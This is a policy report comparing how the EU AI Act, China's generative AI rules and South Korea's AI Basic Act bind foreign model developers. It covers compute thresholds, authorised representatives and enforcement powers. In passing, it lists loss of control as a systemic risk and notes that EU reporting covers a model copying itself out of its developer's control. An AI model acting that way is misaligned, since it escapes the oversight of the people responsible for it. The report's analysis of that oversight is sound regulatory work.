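# Market-access safety rules for AI: do they bind foreign developers equally?

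## What is a market-access safety rule, and what would equal treatment mean?

A market-access rule applies to anyone who supplies a product in a jurisdiction, wherever the supplier is from. Most product safety law works this way. A company selling a toy in the European Union must make sure it meets EU safety requirements and put the CE mark on it to declare that it does. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance says these rules apply wherever the toy is made, and the US International Trade Administration gives American exporters the same advice in *Certifying Your Product with CE Marking*. The toy rules cover a large volume of imports, which the European Parliament's *Toy safety* put at €6.5 billion in 2023, 80% of it from China.

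Some governments now regulate artificial intelligence in the same way. The leading case is the EU AI Act, a 2024 law whose conformity checks are modelled on EU product safety legislation, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains. Under Article 2, a company that supplies an AI model in the EU is covered whether it is based in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou.

A home-based rule, by contrast, binds developers because they are based in a given country or have signed up to a commitment there. The toy equivalent would be a law that made a country's own factories test their paint for lead but exempted imported toys. A recent example in AI is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). They promised President Trump internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee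 to read the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers only those six companies, so a Chinese or European developer can sell to Americans without promising anything. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences even for a signatory that ignores it.

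Origin-based rules treat a developer differently because of its nationality. A ban on toys from one country, however safe the toys, would be an origin-based rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an AI example in which the United States uses export controls and government reviews of foreign investment to block transactions that would give "countries of concern" access to AI-related data and technology.

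### The developers and the basic terms

A model is the core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. A chatbot is a product built around a model. The EU AI Act (2024) sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not customers pay. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, which triggers the provider's duties.

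Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while a US executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher. The US order is no longer in force. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, doubts that compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, measure of risk. A compute threshold is attractive for equal treatment because it applies regardless of nationality, but it can still affect developers unevenly, since those with less hardware will exceed it less often.

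Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anybody can download and run these open-weight models. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The companies at issue come mostly from the United States, China and Europe. The large American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia, the remaining signatory of the White House accord, is mainly a chipmaker. The Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, both known for open-weight models. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company much smaller than the American leaders. The EU is therefore an odd place to test whether safety rules are fair between rivals, because the rivalry politicians discuss most is between the United States and China, and developers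 from both countries are foreign in the EU.

### The race argument

The argument for tying safety rules to sales starts from the fear that rules binding only a country's own developers will put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a government makes its developers test every new model for three months before release, while a rival country's developers have no such duty. The rival's developers release sooner, win customers in every market (including the first country's own), and perhaps use the income to take the technical lead. A government that expects this has a reason not to regulate. The rival government can reason the same way, and both may then settle for weaker rules than either would choose if it could count on the other to regulate too.

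*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", based on the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri cites a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Congress considered in 2025 but did not enact, and Vice President Vance's warning that year that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Companies have made the argument too. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, on the day of the White House accord, Trump described the contest with China as one with a winner and a loser, and said he saw little reason to cooperate while the United States was ahead.

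Under a market-access rule, the rival's developers must also pass the three-month test before they can sell in the first country's market, so they no longer get a head start with customers there. The first government can do this without a treaty or inspectors in the rival's laboratories.

The relief is only partial, because the rival's developers can sell as before in their home market and in any third country without such a rule. The regulating country's developers could in principle also release an untested version abroad, but if they find it cheaper to make one version for everybody, the home rule will slow them everywhere. The same might happen to the foreign developers, in which case the rule would shape what they sell outside the regulator's territory, an outcome known as the Brussels Effect. How much a market-access rule eases the fear of falling behind therefore depends heavily on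 how much the rival's developers want that market.

Abiri rejects this fear, arguing that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a period of unregulated development produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers down a great deal, and if racing ahead really makes a country more secure. Against the first premise, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure, from a 2025 article, can support either side. If leads vanish within months, giving up safety to hold one seems unwise. But a small gap also means that a country could lose first place through a delay of a few months, which is exactly what the worried government fears. The two sides disagree about whether a short lead is worth anything. Abiri thinks it is worth little, but someone who expects the first country to reach a much more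 powerful kind of AI to gain a decisive advantage will disagree.

On the second premise, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, so it seems only suggestive for AI. If Abiri is right about both premises, a country could regulate its own developers without making them much less competitive, and market-access rules would solve a smaller problem than their supporters suppose. The rules would still protect buyers from unsafe foreign products, which is why toy safety rules cover imports.

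### Three senses of equal treatment

Supporters of market-access rules often promise a "level playing field". The phrase appears in *Recital 21* of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, under which the rules should apply to providers "in a non-discriminatory manner" whether they come from the EU or elsewhere. People can mean at least three things by the phrase.

Equal treatment can mean **the same legal duties**. Every provider of a given kind of model must test it, document it and report serious incidents. This is the easiest sense to check, because it mostly requires reading the law. Small differences are still possible, though. A foreign provider may have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU to hold its documents and answer the regulator, which a provider with an EU headquarters doesn't need to do.

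Equal treatment could mean **the same cost relative to the business at stake**. The same duties can burden two companies very differently, depending on how much each sells in the market and what staff it already has. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) studied how the Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They point out that some compliance guidance assumes a company has an inventory of its AI systems and access to specialist lawyers and engineers, which a multinational is more likely to have than a small technology supplier. They also describe companies that may fall outside the Act but still have to produce evidence about testing and data quality because a European customer's contract requires it. Their desk study uses business scenarios, so it identifies where costs arise but doesn't measure them.

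Equal cost can conflict with equal duties. The EU gives small companies some relief from the Act's requirements, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extended similar relief to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Lawmakers make the duties less uniform in this way in the hope of a fairer burden.

In one sense, a rule treats developers equally if it does not change which of them win customers or which of them lead technically. These are separate outcomes, because a developer could lose all its European customers and still build the best model in the world.

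Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a safety rule. If a foreign model fails a fair safety test and its customers go elsewhere, the rule has worked as intended. The Council of the EU expects its new toy rules to make competition between European and imported toys more even because fewer unsafe toys will remain on sale. So a shift in customers counts as a tilt only if it comes from something other than safety, such as a company's nationality, its size or the share of its business in the regulated market.

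A made-up example shows how the first sense can hold while the others fail. Two developers sell comparable, equally safe models in a country that requires testing and documentation. Each must spend €20 million a year to comply. The domestic developer sells €2 billion a year there, so the rule costs it 1% of those sales. The foreign developer sells €40 million, so the rule costs it 50%. The law treats them identically, but the foreign developer will probably leave, and its customers will probably switch to the domestic one. If the smaller developer were the domestic one, the same law would favour its foreign competitor, which is the more natural worry in Europe, where a local start-up may compete with a much larger American company.

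Equal relative costs would not guarantee equal treatment in the third sense either. Suppose compliance costs every developer 5% of its sales in the regulated country. A domestic developer that makes 90% of its worldwide sales there pays 4.5% of its total revenue, while a foreign rival that makes 10% of its sales there pays 0.5%. The foreign rival keeps a larger share of its revenue for research and for price cuts in other countries. A market-access rule can therefore hurt domestic developers even if its text is neutral and its costs are proportionate to local sales.

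### The case for and the case against

The best argument for market-access rules is that a government can apply them to foreign developers. It usually cannot inspect a laboratory abroad, but it can set the terms on which a product enters its own market, and companies that dislike the terms can stay out. Buyers get the same protection whoever made the model, and domestic developers do not face exempt competitors at home. A European Parliament report proposed to go further and bar models from the EU market unless their developers had respected EU copyright rules during training, even where the training took place outside Europe. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes this as a substitute for legal authority abroad. The proposal has no legal force, and it is unclear whether it is compatible with world trade rules.

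The best argument against market-access rules is their limited reach. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a domestic regulator has no authority over a foreign provider that does not sell into its territory, or over a foreign state that runs models on its own machines. For some dangers, those may be the developers and users that matter most, and a rule that misses them does little to slow a race. Developers may also decide that a country with a modest market is not worth the trouble. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises this risk of "regulatory flight" for the United Kingdom, and adds that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. In the worst case for the regulating country, foreign developers withdraw their products and continue their research at home, while its own developers, who have no other home market, still bear the cost of complying.

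## How does the EU AI Act bind a model developer based outside Europe?

The EU AI Act binds foreign developers that supply a model in the EU. A developer in Hangzhou that offers a chatbot to people in Spain has the same duties as a developer in Paris, and must also appoint a representative inside the EU.

An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It barely changed the duties of model providers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows those duties in their current form. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide much of the practical detail. The guidelines are not binding, because only the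 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for model providers and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that reads the Act differently should expect to defend its reading in court.

### Supplying a model in the EU

Article 2 ties the model duties to supply in the EU, so a French developer that supplied its model only in Japan would seem to have no such duties. The article also exempts models that a developer builds solely for scientific research, and it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

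The Act's rules for AI systems (the finished products that contain models) cover a foreign company even if it never sells its system in the EU, as long as people there use the system's output. The rules for models have no such clause, so whether they bind a foreign developer depends on what counts as placing a model on the EU market.

The supply must happen "in the course of a commercial activity", though it can be free. The European Commission gives a long list of routes that qualify:

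- an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines
- a cloud computing service
- a chatbot on a website, or a mobile app in an app store
- a download from a public repository, or a software library
- a physical copy, or a copy on the customer's own computers.

The Commission says the Act also covers models that a company uses only in-house if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A foreign developer therefore can't avoid the Act by having no European office, charging nothing or keeping the model on servers at home.

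A developer can also supply the EU market indirectly. Suppose a Chinese developer licenses its model to a company in Singapore, which uses it in an app it sells in Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the Chinese developer is the model's provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

The Chinese developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding EU distribution and use, for instance in the licence. If the app maker sells in the EU anyway, it becomes the provider. Every model in use in Europe therefore has someone responsible for it, but the app maker may know little about how the model was trained and will probably struggle to document it. If the app maker is European, the exclusion has moved the burden from a foreign developer to a European firm.

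A contractor that develops a model for another company to market under that company's name does not count as the provider, but a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository still does. When several organisations build a model together, the project's coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides these cases individually.

### What every provider must do

Article 53 sets four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must:

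- write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have reserved their rights
- publish a summary of the content used in training, on a template from the AI Office.

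According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, its training data, the computing resources used and its energy consumption. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A provider can launch a model without the Commission's prior approval, which it would need for a new medicine. But it must already have fulfilled its duties and be able to prove this if the AI Office asks.

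### What providers of systemic-risk models must add

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI among the systemic risks.

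Some of these duties apply to what happens outside Europe. A provider that keeps a model's weights on servers in Texas or Guizhou must secure those servers. The Commission also expects a report if somebody steals the weights or if the model copies itself out of the developer's control.

The European Commission also wants providers to manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run, which it treats as the beginning of a model's life. It isn't obvious how this fits with the exemption in Article 2 for research and development before a model is on the market. One plausible reading is that a developer that never supplies the model in the EU has no obligations for the training period, while one that does supply it must show that it managed the risks from the start.

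### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, which can leave a developer unsure how much testing is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting the duties. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright help any provider comply with Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the small number of providers with duties under Article 55.

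A developer that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission will mostly check whether the developer keeps its commitments. A developer that refuses the Code still has all the Act's duties and must show another adequate way of meeting them, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that such a developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A developer that signs only some chapters gets the benefits only for those chapters.

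Following the Code is not a complete defence, though. The Act gives stronger protection to providers that follow European harmonised standards. Under a principle of EU product law called the presumption of conformity, authorities assume that these providers meet their duties to the extent that the standards cover them. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

### The duty that only foreign providers bear

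Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the EU market. The appointment must be in writing, and the representative must be established in the EU. (Open-source models are exempt here too, unless they pose systemic risk.)

The representative has four tasks. It must:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, where relevant, Article 55
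- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model enters the market, along with the provider's contact details
- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, on a reasoned request
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The provider must give the representative what it needs to carry out its tasks. The authorities may deal with the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it, so the AI Office can send questions to an address in Dublin, for example, without having to pursue a company in another jurisdiction.

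The rules on ending the arrangement are stricter than in an ordinary service contract. On paper, the representative that a foreign provider has to appoint must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking its duties. It must also tell the AI Office immediately and give its reasons.

How well the authorised representative requirement works probably depends on whom the provider appoints. The Act allows any person or firm in the EU that accepts a written mandate to serve, and does not require independence from the provider. A large American company can apparently appoint its own Irish subsidiary, which is unlikely to report its parent to the authorities. A smaller laboratory with no European office would have to hire an outside firm, which may check the documents more carefully if it has a reputation to protect.

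The duty to appoint a representative in the EU treats providers differently according to where they are established, but it applies equally to American, Chinese and British companies. It gives European authorities someone to hold to account when a provider is outside their reach, as a foreign one may be and a French one is not. With toys, an importer in the EU usually fills this role. The Act defines importers only for AI systems, however, so a model supplied over the internet may not have one. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes such representatives as a cornerstone of EU digital and product safety law, with similar requirements in the rules for personal data, online platforms and medical devices.

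### The compute tests

The Act and the guidelines use training compute to decide who has which duties. There are three tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model, and Article 53 applies |
| More than 10^25 FLOP in total | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and the systemic-risk duties apply |
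| A company modifies another developer's model using more than a third of the original training compute | The Commission normally treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model |

The 10^23 test and the one-third test are only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it performs one narrow task.

People outside a company can often estimate its training compute from two published numbers. Developers train a language model on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly six operations: two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct it. The usual estimate is therefore

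training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has a different design, known as a mixture of experts. It contains 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Since the threshold measures operations actually performed, the sensible adaptation is to count the 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

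6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about a third of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and an error of that size would still leave the total below the threshold. With the same design, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach it.

The estimate leaves out later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. Both count toward the legal total, and the data generation counts even if the developer throws most of the data away. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count. For DeepSeek-V3, the omitted computing would have to be twice that of the main training run to push the model over the threshold, which seems unlikely.

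A developer that uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may have to count the computing that generated those outputs but not the computing that trained the stronger model. This exclusion could affect competition, because two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold if one was trained from scratch and the other was distilled.

These thresholds measure training compute, though they are often mistaken for parameter counts, perhaps because the Commission explains that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters. In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the general-purpose threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds it. Putting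 all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the systemic-risk threshold.

Outsiders can't easily do this calculation for the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep parameter and token counts secret. The companies can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. A provider that knows its model will cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate and explaining how it was made. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins.

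### Models on the wrong side of the line

The Commission can impose heavier duties on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP by designating it as posing systemic risk, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The heavier duties start when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

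The standard rises as the technology improves. DeepSeek-V3 is now two years old and well behind the best models, so its capabilities alone would be a weak ground for designating it today. A newer model that matched the leaders on a small training budget would be a much stronger candidate. The power to designate models is important for equal treatment because, without it, a developer that trained efficiently or used distillation could sell an equally dangerous model with fewer duties.

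A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses systemic risk even with good safeguards.

Such arguments may become common. A note on the Code, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, explains that the safety chapter was written assuming about 5 to 15 providers, while some estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If those estimates are right, the threshold will increasingly cover ordinary models from mid-sized companies, some of them European. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the text as amended in July 2026.

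### Powers and dates

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the Commission's guidelines set out:

- Article 91: request documents and information
- Article 92: evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts
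- Article 93: require the provider to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it
- Article 101: fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has broad powers to evaluate AI models. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company doesn't see how officials are testing the model. Providers must give the Commission access to the weights if it needs them for the evaluation, even though the weights are most developers' most valuable asset.

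In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, on request, give access to the file.

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions aren't enough.

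The ceiling on fines is legally the same for every company, but because it depends on *worldwide* turnover, it can be much higher relative to EU sales for a large foreign company with a small European business. An American company with €10 billion in global sales, including €40 million in the EU, faces a maximum fine of €300 million, or more than seven years of its EU sales. A French company with €500 million in global sales, including €300 million in the EU, faces a maximum of €15 million, or less than three weeks of its EU sales. The actual fine would depend on the case, and the Commission may reduce it for a company that has carried out commitments under the Code.

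Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. They don't have to retrain it if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps that remain. The extra time is available to companies of any nationality that were already selling in Europe, but not to newcomers.

The Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same main training run as one model, so a company that keeps refining a base model from 2024 can apparently keep the 2027 deadline for the refined versions.

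### One launch, two laboratories

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou and another in Lyon each plan to sell a large model in the EU through an API and a chatbot app. Each expects to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP in training, and neither will publish the weights.

Both laboratories must notify the Commission before training starts, because both already know that they will cross the threshold. The timing may differ if the Hangzhou laboratory trains its model only for China and considers Europe only later. The Act defines a provider as anyone who places a model on the EU market, so the duty to notify seems to begin only when the laboratory decides to launch there. The Lyon laboratory will nearly always plan to launch in Europe from the start.

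During training, both developers must assess systemic risks, test the model and protect their data centres. Before launch, they must write the technical documentation, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Both can sign the Code of Practice or propose another way to comply. Their duties at this stage are identical, though the Lyon laboratory's lawyers have probably worked with European copyright law before.

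The Hangzhou laboratory must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate, hand over its documentation and let the representative verify that it has met its duties. Its competitor in Lyon keeps its own documents, and Article 54 doesn't require anyone to check them before launch. The Hangzhou laboratory's representative must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, whereas Article 53 sets no fixed period for the provider itself.

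Some months after both models go on sale, criminals use each of them to shut down a hospital's computers. Each laboratory must report the attack to the AI Office. When officials want to know more, they write directly to the Lyon laboratory. They can write to the Hangzhou laboratory's representative, which must supply the documents they need and cooperate with the investigation.

Suppose it emerges that both laboratories hid bad test results. An employee of either company can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The Hangzhou laboratory also has a representative, which the Lyon laboratory does not. That representative must resign and tell the AI Office why, and the Hangzhou laboratory will need a new one before it can launch its next model in the EU.

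From this point, the law again treats the Lyon and Hangzhou laboratories alike. The Commission can inspect either model, fine either company up to the same maximum and order either model off the EU market. If it orders both off, the Lyon laboratory loses its home market, while the Hangzhou laboratory can still sell in China.

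## How do China, South Korea and American states bind foreign developers?

China, South Korea, California and New York all have AI rules that can cover a developer based elsewhere. China's rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and South Korea's apply when AI affects people in Korea. California's rules apply to companies that train very large models. New York's will apply from January 2027 to very large models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Of the four, only China requires clearance before launch.

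### China's rules for public services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists national security and the public interest among the aims. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", so the rules control political speech as well as the kinds of danger that worry European regulators.

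China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (Article 2, in AGORA's English version). They don't cover a company or laboratory that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to that public. An American developer that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in China therefore has no duties under them, and neither does a Chinese company that uses a model only in-house.

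In China, an AI service offered to the public needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". An earlier draft would have required every provider serving the public to undergo the assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but it almost certainly covers a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

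TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, sets out what an assessment involves. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The provider sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can run its own tests. The outcome, which officials call a filing, works in practice as a licence.

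By 1 November 2025 the CAC had accepted filings for 611 generative AI services, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). Local offices had registered another 306 applications that use an already filed model. Registration is lighter than a full filing, and it helps Chinese developers because a start-up can use it to build on a filed model from Alibaba but not on an unfiled one from OpenAI.

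Since September 2025, providers must also label what their models generate, with a visible or audible notice on content that could mislead people and a hidden mark in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. This duty is the same for Chinese and foreign companies.

### What China asks only of foreign companies

The tests don't depend on a developer's nationality. Differences in treatment between Chinese and foreign developers come from Article 23, which requires foreign investment in generative AI services to comply with China's foreign investment laws. Those laws have long capped foreign ownership of many online services at 50%, although since 2024 the government has lifted the cap for some services in pilot zones such as Beijing and Shanghai.

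Article 20 covers foreign companies that serve Chinese users without complying. It lets the CAC tell other organisations, such as network operators, to take technical measures against the service, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking requires neither the developer's cooperation nor assets to seize, so it works equally well against a company with no office in China.

App stores can enforce the rules too. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun. The store told the apps' makers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry. The Interim Measures took effect two weeks later, so older licensing rules were already enough to keep ChatGPT services out of the store.

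### Has China approved a foreign model?

China has cleared AI services from two foreign companies, Apple and Samsung, though neither service is a general chatbot like ChatGPT. On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a list of seven services for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The other five were for phones from the Chinese makers Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia.

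Samsung's clearance is weak evidence that a foreign model can pass. On the day of the announcement, Samsung agreed to put models from the Chinese developer ModelBest on several of its flagship phones, according to KrASIA's *ModelBest’s on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*.

Apple offers stronger evidence that China has approved a foreign company's model. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives a filing number for Apple Intelligence that is separate from the numbers for two Alibaba models. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the features run on Apple's own models, but adds that Apple trained a China-only model with Alibaba's help. The approved model may therefore be one that Apple doesn't sell anywhere else.

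Apple also had to change the product around the model. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) describes the main differences:

- Alibaba's Qwen takes the place of ChatGPT for broad questions, image analysis and drafting text from scratch
- requests that the phone can't handle go to servers in China instead of Apple's own private cloud
- a content filter runs on the phone itself
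- a phone sold in mainland China keeps the Chinese version even when its owner travels abroad.

Apple's models will mostly summarise, translate and edit, while a Chinese model will answer the open-ended questions on which the CAC is strictest. Apple planned to launch the features in December 2026, about two years after American users got theirs. The filing covered only iPhones at first, so Apple needed a further registration for tablets and laptops. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) reported in November that Apple had obtained it.

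Few AI developers could copy this approach. Apple sells many phones in China and can add a Chinese partner's model to them without giving up its main business. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their own general-purpose models, so they would have little left to sell if they replaced those models with Qwen.

### American companies' own restrictions

American developers also keep themselves out of China. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from countries it does not support. Anthropic went further in September 2025, citing national security, and barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported places such as China, even if the companies themselves are based elsewhere.

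These restrictions also prevent uses that Chinese law doesn't prohibit. For example, the Interim Measures don't stop a Chinese bank from using an American model internally, but the bank can't buy access from a developer that refuses to sell to it.

Chinese rules and American developers' own policies overlap, so it is hard to say how much business the rules cost those developers. People in Shanghai could subscribe to ChatGPT only if OpenAI changed its own policy and the CAC allowed the service. The companies' own decisions are partly responsible for the lost sales, but those decisions were easier to make because the Chinese market was already mostly closed.

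### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in Korea, as IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains. This test is wider than the EU's test for models, since a developer can affect Korean users without choosing to sell to them.

South Korea requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label what it generates. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes heavier duties for two kinds of system. Articles 33 to 35 of the law cover high-impact AI, meaning systems used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. Article 32 covers high-performance AI, whose developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A system can fall into both groups.

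South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The large Hangzhou laboratory imagined earlier, which planned to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have the EU's heaviest duties but none under Article 32 of the Korean law.

A foreign company without an address in Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it is large enough. The International Trade Administration lists three thresholds, any one of which may be enough:

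- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea during the last three months of that year.

A smaller company may also need an agent if the Ministry of Science and ICT has fined it for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. When the ministry set out its plans, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two as examples of companies the rules would cover.

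A foreign developer's agent in South Korea answers government inquiries and is responsible for safety reports (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026). A Korean developer needs no agent because the ministry can contact it directly. The EU's similar requirement generally covers small foreign providers too.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the size thresholds arbitrary in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It recommends stricter oversight only for high-impact systems, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. The objection is fair for total revenue, since that threshold can cover a large company that does very little AI business in Korea. But under ITIF's proposal, a foreign chatbot with five million Korean users might have no local agent if none of its uses counted as high-impact. The number of Korean users seems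 a better reason to require an agent than the company's total revenue.

South Korea's fines are small. A company that fails to appoint an agent, notify users or obey a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), or 0.3% of annual AI revenue for a company that just meets the AI revenue threshold. A suspension order, which the ministry can issue if a service threatens safety, would matter more to a developer of OpenAI's size.

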